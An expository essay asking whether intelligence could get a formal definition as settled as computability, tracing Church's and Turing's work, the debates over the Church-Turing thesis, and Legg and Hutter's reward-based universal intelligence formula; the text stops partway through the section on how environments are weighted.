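# Could Intelligence Ever Get a Formal Definition as Settled as Computability?

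## What would make a definition of intelligence settled?

Researchers have tried to define the everyday ideas of computability and intelligence exactly. In the 1930s the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a mathematical definition of calculating by rote, and nearly all specialists still accept the result. Researchers have proposed many more definitions of intelligence but agree on them much less. Psychologists have tested for intelligence since 1905 and computer scientists have written formulas for it, yet Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still finds no widely accepted definition. Whether this could change depends partly on what "settled" means, and computability is the obvious place to look for a standard.

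### What Church and Turing made exact

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with exactly one output. Doubling a number is a function. Another function, T, takes any formula built from letters with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and returns 1 if the formula is a tautology (true whichever of its letters are true or false) and 0 otherwise.

T has an effective method, which is roughly a recipe that a person could follow without thinking. The conditions for one, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), are these:

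1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
4. The person doing so needs no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

The method for T is the truth table. A person following it writes one row for every way of making the letters true or false, works out the formula's value in each row from fixed tables, and answers 1 if every row comes out true and 0 otherwise. "If p and q, then p" has two letters, so its table has four rows, and the formula is true in all of them. "If p, then q" is false in the row where p is true and q is false, so the answer is 0. A formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ rows, which is over a billion for thirty letters. Nobody would finish that by hand, but the method still counts as effective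 because the conditions concern what is possible in principle.

The list's main weakness is that it bans insight without explaining what insight is. Turing avoided this problem by describing a device so simple that the question of insight does not arise. A Turing machine is an abstract device that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that has an effective method. The converse, that every function a Turing machine computes has an effective method, is easy to show because a person with a pencil can follow the machine's table by rote. Anyone who accepts the thesis can therefore replace the vague question of whether a function has an effective method with the exact question of whether a Turing machine can compute it.

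### Defining, measuring and testing

Disputes about intelligence often confuse defining it, measuring it and testing for it. Defining a property means saying what it is, measuring it means assigning amounts of it to things, and testing for it means estimating the amount from a sample. Psychologists can calculate an IQ score, for instance, without defining intelligence. They scale the raw results so that the average is 100, and the score shows where a person stands relative to some group.

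In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) use randomness to explain how a definition differs from a test. Roughly, an infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity that would let someone compress it. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical checks, and a sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build a sequence on a regular pattern, tune it to pass, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that the tests will fall short of it. Their definition of intelligence covers every environment a computer could generate, while any actual test can try an agent (anything that perceives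 and acts) in only finitely many.

Chen complains that most existing definitions of intelligence are impractical to test, and counts testability in a definition's favour. It is reasonable to want testability in a definition meant for comparing people with machines, but a definition doesn't seem to need it to become settled. People accept Turing's definition of computability even though it provides no general procedure for checking whether a given program will ever finish.

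### Carnap's criteria and the four marks

Church and Turing did what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which is replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. Carnap set out the idea in *Logical Foundations of Probability*, and Chen applies it to intelligence. Carnap thought an explication should be judged on whether it is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals. He thought it made little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong, because the original concept is vague. He gave four criteria for judging how satisfactory an explication is.

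One criterion is similarity to the old concept. People should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed. Carnap's example is "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes mammals, giving up some similarity for better science. But a new concept can differ too much from the old one. Chen points out that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but would have nothing to do with intelligence.

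Exactness requires precise rules for using the new concept. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition of intelligence does poorly here because it relies on "understand" and "learn well", which are about as unclear as "intelligence" itself. A concept is fruitful if it can support many general statements, whether empirical laws or theorems. Carnap ranked simplicity last and wanted only as much of it as the other three criteria allow.

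These criteria are good for grading a proposal. They are less good for telling when a question is closed, since several rival proposals might all score well. For that it helps to ask what the definition of computability has that a merely respectable proposal lacks. Four marks stand out:

- **Specialists accept it.** By 1948 Turing could write that logicians agreed on his rendering of "purely mechanical".
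- **It does not depend on the notation chosen.** Church's version used a process of repeated substitution and looked nothing like a machine with a tape, but the two definitions pick out the same functions.
- **Theorems rest on it.** Church and Turing used it to show that no effective method can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To rule out all possible methods, including ones nobody has thought of, they needed an exact account of what a method is.
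- **It decides new cases without fresh argument.** If someone invents a function tomorrow, finding out whether it is computable may take a hard proof, but it won't take a debate about what "computable" means.

A definition can have one of these marks without the others, and acceptance alone is easy to get. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints a statement, signed by 52 experts, that describes intelligence as a very general mental capability involving, "among other things", reasoning, planning and learning quickly. That is a fair amount of agreement, but "among other things" leaves the list open, and no theorem follows from the statement. The signatories would still have to argue about whether an unfamiliar animal or machine that plans well but learns slowly is intelligent.

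### What psychologists have meant by intelligence

The same collection holds about seventy definitions, half of them by psychologists. Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford version of the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". V. A. C. Henmon defined it as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and Walter Bingham defined it as the ability "to solve new problems". Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

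Boring's version turns a test into a definition, and the objection about randomness applies to it directly. Two years earlier, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman (1921) had warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale, because no existing scale could cover every kind of material at every level of ability. He wanted psychologists to keep looking for outside criteria.

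His warning was part of a symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* with views from fourteen leading investigators. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise with twenty-four experts, but their views did not converge. According to Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, the framework for sorting the 1986 definitions had fifty-five categories and combinations of categories, and expert views may have grown farther apart between the two rounds. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, see more continuity, with learning and adaptation to the environment prominent in both rounds and metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking, as the main addition.

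Legg and Hutter find that nearly all the definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an environment, and that many tie it to succeeding at something in situations the individual could not fully foresee. This agreement is real but limited, because "adapting to the environment" includes too much. Stephen Colvin, another contributor in 1921, objected that it includes the instinctive behaviour of ants, bees and wasps, and proposed the capacity to learn instead. Legg and Hutter observe that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman borrowed a sharper objection from the psychologist Ernst Meumann, that "general adaptability" does not indicate how much different kinds of adaptation are worth.

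The everyday concept of intelligence also varies from place to place. This is a problem for Carnap's similarity criterion, because an explication that closely matches one version of the concept will match others less well. Sternberg and Kaufman report that Chewa adults in Zambia count cooperativeness and obedience as important to intelligence, and that *ngware*, a word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people.

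Even among Western psychologists, two disagreements go deeper than wording. One is whether intelligence is a capacity to learn or an ability one has now. By Woodrow's definition, a young child may well be more intelligent than an adult, since children pick up new things quickly, but judged by present ability, the adult is far ahead. Henmon's definition includes both capacity and possession, so it doesn't settle cases where they conflict. Legg and Hutter treat the question as one of time scale. Solving a hard problem at once may only show experience, and solving it after a long time may only show patience, because blind trial and error eventually works. They choose learning as fast as the problem allows. That choice is sensible, but someone who cares about present competence has no obvious reason to accept it.

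Colvin wrote that most tests examine what a person has already learned and infer the capacity to learn from that. He noted that this inference works only if everyone tested had the same opportunity to learn the material.

The other disagreement is about whether intelligence is one ability or many. Arthur Jensen defined it as a general factor running through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi called it a composite of several functions. Thorndike firmly believed it was many abilities. He argued that the child who is best in a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and he expected this to remain true even if all thousand had had identical training. He granted that abilities are related closely enough for a score on one to be useful in estimating another. But a tester only takes "a fair sampling" of tasks, and he thought that treating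 the total as a measure of a single power behind every performance contradicted everything then known about the intellect.

A formal definition that combines many abilities into one number has to weight them. Suppose Ann scores 90 on numerical problems and 40 on verbal ones, and Ben scores 60 on both. With equal weights, Ann is ahead by 65 to 60. If verbal problems count three times as much as numerical ones, Ben is ahead by 60 to 52.5, even though neither person's abilities have changed. To rank them, a definition has to fix the weights, and its choice needs a justification that other specialists will accept.

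### Yes or no, and more or less

Computability never faced this problem because it is a yes-or-no property of functions, whereas people usually think of intelligence as a property of agents that comes in degrees. The computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, also in Legg and Hutter's collection, allows for "varying kinds and degrees" of intelligence in people, many animals and some machines.

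A concept that comes in degrees can still be defined exactly. Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes, concepts that rank them and concepts that assign them numbers, as with "warm", "warmer" and temperature, and physicists have defined temperature exactly. But definitions of a concept that comes in degrees have to match in more ways. Two definitions of computability agree if they pick out the same functions, while two definitions of intelligence could pick out the same things as intelligent and still rank them differently, or rank them identically but differ on how far apart they are.

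Intelligence is also difficult to define because an agent's performance depends on its environment, whereas whether a function is computable does not depend on where anyone computes it. Anyone who defines intelligence as success across environments therefore has to say which environments count and how much weight to give each.

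## How did mathematicians come to agree on what is computable?

Mathematicians used methods of calculation for over two thousand years without defining what a method was. They had little need for a definition, because people could test a proposed method, such as one for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, by trying it. In the 1920s, logicians took up a problem that turned out to have no method of solution, and proving this required a definition of what counts as a method.

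### The problem that needed a definition

The German mathematician David Hilbert had been asking for decision methods since at least 1900. The tenth problem on his list of that year asks for a process that determines in finitely many operations whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1921, his student Heinrich Behmann described a more general aim, which was to find a procedure that uses "entirely mechanical calculation", without any thinking, to determine whether any given mathematical statement is true. Behmann probably also coined the name Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem".

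The version that mattered most concerns first-order logic, a system that adds "for all", "there exists" and relations between things to the "and", "or" and "not" of truth tables. The problem is to find an effective method that determines whether any given formula of the system is provable. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. They expected someone to solve it, which was reasonable because logicians already had methods for parts of the system. In 1915, Leopold Löwenheim had found one for the part whose predicates each apply to a single thing, which can express "x is red" but not "x is taller than y". The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said in a lecture that he did not expect a method for the whole system. But he could not have proved that none existed without an exact account of what counts as a method.

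### Primitive recursion

A natural way to define what is computable is to start from a few trivial functions and list the permitted ways of building new ones. Thoralf Skolem did this in 1923 with what logicians now call the primitive recursive functions. The starting points are zero and the operation of adding one. A new function can be built by feeding the result of one function into another, or by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting from its value at n to its value at n + 1. Addition is then repeated adding of one, multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. Every loop in such a calculation has a length fixed before the loop begins, so the calculation always finishes.

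The class includes nearly every function in ordinary arithmetic. The computer scientists Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, quote the logician Henk Barendregt's remark that for some time people thought it contained all the intuitively computable functions. Then in 1928 Ackermann described a function that falls outside it. His idea was to continue the series of addition, multiplication and exponentiation, with each new operation repeating the one before. A later and simpler version has three rules:

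- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Anyone can follow these rules by rote. A(1, 1) is 3, A(2, 2) is 7 and A(3, 3) is 61, but A(4, 4) has too many digits for anyone to write out. The first number, m, sets the level in the series of operations. Each primitive recursive function nests its loops to a fixed depth, so some level of the series eventually outgrows it. A(n, n) moves up a level each time n increases, so it eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function.

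Logicians didn't need a definition of "calculable" to see that Ackermann's function was calculable. The informal concept was vague, but it was clear enough for a single counterexample to rule out a proposed formal definition. Counterexamples rarely settle disputes about intelligence. Someone who defines intelligence as adaptation to the environment, for instance, can respond to Colvin's ants and bees by accepting that they are intelligent.

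### Church's definition and Post's complaint

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, came to the question through a system of logic he had invented. The system turned out to be inconsistent, but part of it survived as the lambda calculus, a notation for describing functions and working out their values by substitution. It represents the number 2 as the instruction to apply a function twice. Adding 2 and 3 by substitution gives the instruction to apply a function five times. Church's student Stephen Kleene spent 1931 to 1933 finding out which functions the notation could define. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene recalls that logicians came "quite unexpectedly" to accept lambda-definability as an exact description of the functions that have algorithms.

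Church suggested using it as the definition of effective calculability. The logician Kurt Gödel regarded this as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935. Gödel thought it might be better to write down axioms for the generally accepted properties of calculability and see what followed from them. In 1934 he presented his own candidate, general recursion, which built on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if one can derive each of its values from a finite set of equations by replacing letters with numbers and equals with equals. The three rules for Ackermann's function are such a set. But Gödel later said he had not been at all convinced that his concept covered every possible form of recursion.

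Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions and the general recursive functions are the same. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936), Church then proposed this class as a definition of effective calculability. In support, he argued that a function can be counted as calculable if a system of logic can prove each of its values, one explicit step at a time. For the system to be usable, each rule of proof has to be an effective operation. Church took this to mean that each rule is recursive, and it follows that the function is recursive too. But someone who suspects that some effective operations are not recursive will suspect the same of single steps, and Church gave them little reason not to. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg calls the assumption that each rule is recursive the argument's "stumbling block".

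The American logician Emil Post had a different complaint, that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition. Post thought Church had discovered something about the limits of human mathematical powers, and that calling it a definition would blind people to the need to keep checking it. The history of primitive recursion supports Post. If textbooks had defined "calculable" as membership in Skolem's class, Ackermann's function would have been incalculable by definition, and readers might have taken it for a curiosity rather than a refutation of the definition. Kleene later named the claim "Church's thesis", which at least makes clear that it could be false.

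### Turing's argument from the limits of a clerk

In 1935 Alan Turing attended lectures in Cambridge by the mathematician Max Newman, who explained that a constructive process is one that a machine could carry out. Turing set out to say what sort of machine. At the time a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his machine on such a person. The argument starts from the clerk's limits:

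1. The clerk writes symbols in squares on paper, and there are only finitely many kinds of symbol. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that the clerk would confuse them.
2. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Call the limit B. Nobody can tell at a glance whether two very long rows of nines are the same length, so the clerk has to compare them bit by bit.
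3. When the clerk looks at new squares, they lie within some fixed distance, L, of squares that the clerk was just looking at.
4. The clerk has finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the clerk does next, and also the next state of mind.
5. The work breaks down into simple operations. Each one changes at most one symbol or shifts the clerk's view, and may also change the clerk's state of mind.

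We can build a machine with one internal condition for each of the clerk's states of mind and a scanner that sees B squares and moves up to L squares at a time. Its behaviour depends only on its condition and what it scans. There are finitely many conditions and finitely many possible views, so a finite table can list what the machine does in every case. By following the table, the machine goes through the same steps as the clerk.

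This machine is slightly more powerful than a Turing machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time. A Turing machine can match it by reading the B squares one after another and using extra internal conditions to keep track of what it has read. With ten symbols and a view of five squares, there are 100,000 possible views, so the table is long but finite.

Adding 1 to a binary number shows how a state of mind becomes a line in a table. The clerk starts at the rightmost digit, remembering that there is a 1 to carry. If the digit is 1, the clerk changes it to 0, moves one square left and keeps carrying. If the square holds 0 or is blank, the clerk writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), the clerk changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 to a 1, which gives 1100 (twelve). A machine needs one condition for "carrying" and one for "finished", and it can produce the right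 digits by following the table without understanding what carrying is.

One of the easier premises to doubt is that any calculation can be done on a one-dimensional tape. Turing thought readers would agree that nothing essential depends on paper having two dimensions, but Robin Gandy, his former doctoral student, complained that this argument was much too brief. If a clerk's page becomes one long strip, squares that were next to each other can end up far apart, and it isn't obvious that the same limits on the clerk's view still apply. Dershowitz and Gurevich similarly ask how certain it is that a string of symbols can encode every elaborate data structure. These doubts concern gaps in the argument, and nobody has found a function that a clerk with a flat sheet could calculate and a Turing machine could not.

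Turing found a way to leave the clerk's states of mind out of the argument. They look like a more serious problem, since they might be capable of far more than a set of levers and wheels. But the clerk could do a single step, write a note explaining how to continue, go away and forget the work, and later resume it from the note. Each note has to contain instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The notes and the symbols on the tape then determine the whole computation.

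Turing's analysis persuaded the people whom Church's definition had not. Gödel later said that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical calculation beyond any doubt. Church wrote in a review that Turing's definition, unlike his own, made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident. Post independently arrived at nearly the same picture, in which a worker follows fixed directions to mark and erase strokes in a row of boxes. Turing's analysis was more convincing because he started from what everyone already meant by calculating by rote and asked what such work could involve. Church had found the same class of functions but had not given a comparable reason to think that a clerk couldn't compute a function outside it.

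### Why diagonalisation does not break the class

Diagonalisation, a standard way to construct a function that is missing from a list, seems at first to threaten any exact definition of computability. Suppose someone has an effective method for listing recipes that always finish, and these recipes compute the functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define a new function, d, by d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. It differs from f₁ at input 1, from f₂ at input 2, and so on, so d is not on the list. Yet anyone can calculate d(n) by finding the nth recipe, applying it to n and adding 1. The method gets its name because it changes the values along the diagonal of a table with a row for each function and a column for each input. The recipes for the primitive recursive functions can be listed in this way, so diagonalisation is a second way to show that some computable functions are not primitive recursive.

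When Church proposed his thesis, Kleene tried to refute it by diagonalising out of the lambda-definable functions. He soon realised that he could not carry out the construction effectively, and by his own account became a supporter of the thesis overnight.

The obstacle is that a list of all Turing machine programs includes programs that never finish on some inputs. Here are four made-up programs, with a dash where a program runs forever:

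| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: always answers 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: doubles the input | 2 | **4** | 6 | 8 |
| 3: halves even numbers, runs forever on odd ones | – | 1 | **–** | 2 |
| 4: squares the input | 1 | 4 | 9 | **16** |

Adding 1 along the diagonal gives d(1) = 1, d(2) = 5 and d(4) = 17. Finding d(3) requires running program 3 on input 3 and adding 1 to the answer, but the program never gives an answer. So neither d nor program 3 has a value at 3, and the two don't differ there. Functions like d, which lack a value for some inputs, are called partial.

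This leaves room for d to be on the list. A Turing machine can follow the recipe for d, so the recipe is one of the programs, say number k. On input k, the recipe is to run program k on input k and add 1. Program k is the recipe itself, so it starts running itself and never finishes. If d(k) were a number, it would have to equal itself plus 1. But d(k) has no value, so there is no contradiction, and d remains in the class.

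To repair the trick, we would first have to strike out every program that runs forever on some input. No Turing machine can do this. If one could, a Turing machine could also compute the repaired version of d, which always has a value, and the contradiction would return. This does not prove the thesis, because there might be an effective method of striking out those programs that no Turing machine can follow. But that method would already be a counterexample to the thesis, so we can't use diagonalisation to find a counterexample unless we already have one.

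Turing used a related argument to settle the Entscheidungsproblem. He showed that no Turing machine can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He then described how to write, for any machine M, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when M ever prints a 0. A Turing machine that could decide whether any formula is provable could therefore also decide whether any machine prints a 0, which is impossible. We need the thesis to conclude from this that no effective method exists. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in 1928 that a computational treatment of logical formulas was to be expected, and they cut that sentence from their 1938 edition.

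### Evidence from examples and from agreement

Besides the argument about the clerk, logicians appeal to two kinds of evidence. One is the record of examples. Turing showed that his machines can generate the digits of π, of e and of every real number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. By 1952 Kleene could report that every calculable function anyone had investigated was computable by a Turing machine. He added that every known way of making new calculable functions from old ones has a counterpart for building new machines from old ones. This second observation is stronger evidence than a long list of functions, because Ackermann got outside primitive recursion by using a new way of building functions. Still, it covers only the known ways. Gandy pointed out that a genius might come up with an entirely new sort of calculation, and Dershowitz and Gurevich note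 that Newton's mechanics lasted much longer than the thesis had when they were writing.

The other kind of evidence is that different definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent. While preparing his paper for publication, Turing learned of Church's proposal and added an outline of a proof that lambda-definability was equivalent to his own notion of computability. Logicians have since added Post's systems for rewriting strings, A. A. Markov's algorithms, register machines (which store whole numbers and can add or subtract 1), and modern programming languages, all of which compute the same class of functions. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Stephen Cole Kleene* (1998) dates the general acceptance of Church's thesis to when experts had proved the first three notions equivalent.

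The logician Georg Kreisel was not impressed by this kind of agreement. He asked what rules out a systematic error, in which all the definitions agree but miss the same thing. Simpler definitions have shared such an error. The primitive recursive functions can be defined by rules for building functions, or as the functions computed by programs whose only loops run for a number of rounds fixed before the loop starts. These definitions look different and provably agree, but both leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable.

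If one definition of computability is convincing, a proof that another is equivalent to it makes the other convincing too. Turing suggested in 1937 that people who found his machines more convincing than Church's calculus could take the proof of equivalence as a justification for the calculus. So most of the support comes from the argument about the clerk, and the equivalence results extend that support to the other definitions. If rival definitions of intelligence turned out to be equivalent, someone would still have to show that at least one of them captures intelligence.

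### Has anyone proved the thesis?

Kleene thought that nobody could prove the Church-Turing thesis, because it equates a formal definition with a vague intuitive idea. Elliott Mendelson replied that vagueness alone doesn't rule out a proof. Logicians already accept a proof of the easy converse, that a clerk can do whatever a Turing machine can, and that proof uses the same vague idea. Gandy considered Turing's analysis of the clerk as rigorous as many accepted mathematical proofs. But Kripke, in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem* (2000), found it hard to see how the analysis could meet modern standards of rigour.

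The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims. The first is that if human calculation has the features Turing listed, then a Turing machine can do all of it. Turing's argument establishes this, at least in outline. The second is that human calculation does have those features, which the first claim can't establish.

Dershowitz and Gurevich took up Gödel's suggestion and tried to prove the thesis from axioms. Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor shows what their four axioms require. At each step, one divides the first number by the second and keeps the second number and the remainder. Starting with 48 and 18, this gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.

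The first axiom is that a method produces a sequence of states, as Euclid's does. The second is that each state is a mathematical structure, roughly some objects with operations defined on them, and that what the objects are makes no difference. Euclid's method works equally well for numbers written in Roman numerals. The third is that a fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step can involve an unlimited search through the current state. The fourth is that the method starts with only undeniably computable operations, such as basic arithmetic. Without this axiom, a "method" could begin with a ready-made solver for Hilbert's tenth problem. Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that any function on the whole numbers computed by a method satisfying these axioms is recursive.

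*What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) reports the objection that the result "moves the goalpost". The theorem is about whatever satisfies the axioms, so it establishes the thesis only if every effective method satisfies them, and that claim is a new thesis much like the old one. Defenders respond that every proof starts from assumptions, and that mathematicians prove things about sets even though someone might question the axioms of set theory. Boker and Dershowitz also acknowledge some circularity in the 2008 proof, because it uses recursiveness to check that the starting state is harmless. Their own earlier version avoids this, and they have shown that it yields the same notion of effectiveness.

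The philosopher Saul Kripke gave another argument, which he set out at length in 2013. He regarded a computation as a special kind of mathematical deduction. For example, if a program's instructions are "set r to 2" and then "add 3 to r", it follows logically that r ends up as 5, just as a theorem follows from premises. Kripke then assumed that first-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument, an assumption logicians call Hilbert's thesis. Gödel had proved in 1929 that whatever follows logically from premises in first-order logic also has a formal proof from them, and Turing had shown that a machine can find every such proof. So a Turing machine can find the result of any computation.

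Every link after Hilbert's thesis is a theorem, so any doubt about the argument must concern Hilbert's thesis or the idea that all computation is deduction. The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that the argument is circular. Someone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis can also imagine a logic stronger than first-order logic whose proofs a person could check by rote but no Turing machine could. Kripke himself said his theorem needs a further thesis to cover likely future computations, though he added that all contemporary logicians believe it.

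These proofs leave some doubt about their premises, but they make that doubt easier to examine. Someone who simply feels that there may be more to calculation than Turing machines can be hard to argue with. Given Dershowitz and Gurevich's axioms, that person has to say which axiom an effective method could break and describe how a clerk would carry out the step that breaks it.

Turing did not think that he had proved the thesis. He wrote in 1936 that all arguments for it are bound to be appeals to intuition, and "for this reason rather unsatisfactory mathematically". In 1954 he discussed a closely related claim, which matched systematic methods with a certain kind of puzzle. He described its status as "something between a theorem and a definition" and thought propaganda suited it better than proof. Elsewhere he compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word people understand well enough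 until they are asked about tomatoes or viruses. An exact definition has to decide such cases, and almost nobody thinks Turing's definition of "systematic method" decides them arbitrarily.

A few mathematicians have dissented. László Kalmár argued in 1959 that effective calculability should never receive an exact definition, because what falls under it keeps changing as mathematics develops. He also dropped the usual requirement that a single method work for all inputs, which brings in cases outside the thesis. Gödel's later objection is more troubling, because he had been so sure that Turing was right. In 1972 he wrote that Turing had disregarded the fact that the mind is constantly developing. A mathematician's states of mind may be finite in number at each stage and still grow without limit, in which case no finite table will cover them all.

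Kleene replied that an algorithm is something one mathematician can describe completely to another before using it. If Kleene hears the description in one finite interview, it can't depend on states of mind that he will only develop years later. This seems to be a sound defence of the thesis, because an effective method has to consist of a finite number of exact instructions. But the defence relies on that definition of a method, so Gödel's point may still hold for mathematicians who invent new ideas as they go. The thesis doesn't limit what they can achieve.

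### An absolute notion, and what the thesis leaves open

In 1946, well before these doubts, Gödel said that Turing computability had given logicians their first absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion (one to do with what people can know or work out). By "absolute" he meant that the definition does not depend on the formalism chosen. Provability, by contrast, is exact only relative to a chosen formal system. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and one can prove more by moving to a stronger system. No final system captures everything provable by correct means. But moving to a stronger system does not make any new functions computable, as Gödel had noticed in 1936.

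So a definition can be completely formal and still depend on the choice of framework. Like provability, an exact definition of intelligence could easily give a different answer in each framework.

Sieg has questioned how secure Gödel's claim that computability is absolute is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* explains that Gödel used computability to define a formal system, but proving that computability is absolute seems to require the notion of a formal system already. The objection concerns which notion has to be explained first, and it includes no example of a function that is computable in one formalism but not in another.

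Turing and Church gave an absolute answer only to the question they asked, which was what functions a rote method can compute. They left open what a method is, and Gurevich doubts that any definition could capture algorithms in full generality. They also didn't address what physical machines can do. Turing's, Church's and Post's definitions are about a person with pencil and paper, so their agreement is no evidence about devices that do things no such person could do. The computer scientist Allen Newell therefore went beyond the evidence when he took that agreement to show that all general notions of mechanism lead to the same functions.

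Such a device is easy to imagine. Suppose a machine takes one moment for its first operation, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many operations in two moments. To find out whether a Turing machine ever stops on a given input, it writes 0 in a square and imitates the Turing machine, changing the 0 to a 1 if the Turing machine stops. After two moments the square holds the right answer, which no Turing machine can compute for every machine and input.

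Nobody knows how to build a machine that accelerates like this, and the laws of physics may forbid it. In 1980 Gandy tried to show that something like the thesis holds for machines as well as people. He assumed that a machine's parts can't be smaller than a certain size and that signals can't travel faster than a certain speed. He then proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a machine obeying his principles can, however many parts it has working at once. His proof doesn't cover analogue machines, whose states vary continuously. It also doesn't cover a proposed computer that would use the way gravity slows time to let an observer receive the result of an endless calculation within a finite period. Its designers say it conflicts with no accepted scientific principle.

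Kripke gave a simpler example, which Boker and Dershowitz quote. Physical theory places few constraints on the digits of constants such as the electron-to-proton mass ratio, and they might form a sequence that no Turing machine can generate. If so, and if time and energy were unlimited, a device that measured the ratio ever more precisely would calculate an uncomputable number.

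## How does the best-known formula for intelligence work?

Turing started from a person calculating by rote and worked out what such a person could do. Legg and Hutter had no equally clear starting point, because people agree much less about what intelligence is. In *Universal Intelligence* they took ten definitions from psychology, looked for what they shared, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then replaced each part of that sentence with mathematics. Where Turing could defend most of his steps by pointing to a limit on what a person can see or remember, Legg and Hutter often had to choose between several reasonable options. Most disputes about their formula concern those choices.

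### Agents, environments and rewards

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The reward gives the agent a goal. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would require the agent to know a language. A reward avoids both problems, in the same way that treats let people train dogs without explaining what they want. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, which may mean winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another.

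One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the agent should always guess one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and a good agent would eventually notice this and change its guess to two.

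They also had to decide what counts as doing well over time. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks with it. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but from round 641 on the second is ahead. The usual way to compare such agents is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but someone has to pick the percentage. At 5%, an agent has little reason to plan more than about twenty rounds ahead.

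Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no percentage to set, so they admitted only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. The coin game breaks this rule, but a version in which a correct guess is worth 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on meets it. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head can expect a total of 0.5. The rule doesn't fix how much early rewards count compared with late ones, so this can differ from one environment to another.

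### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that obeys the reward rule and whose behaviour a Turing machine can compute. Their definition of intelligence therefore relies partly on Turing's definition of computability. These environments can still involve chance, since a program can compute the probability of each result of a coin toss without being able to predict the toss. A larger class would include environments with no finite description, in which nobody could set up a test.

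There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct, which suggests they regard preferring simple patterns as intelligent.

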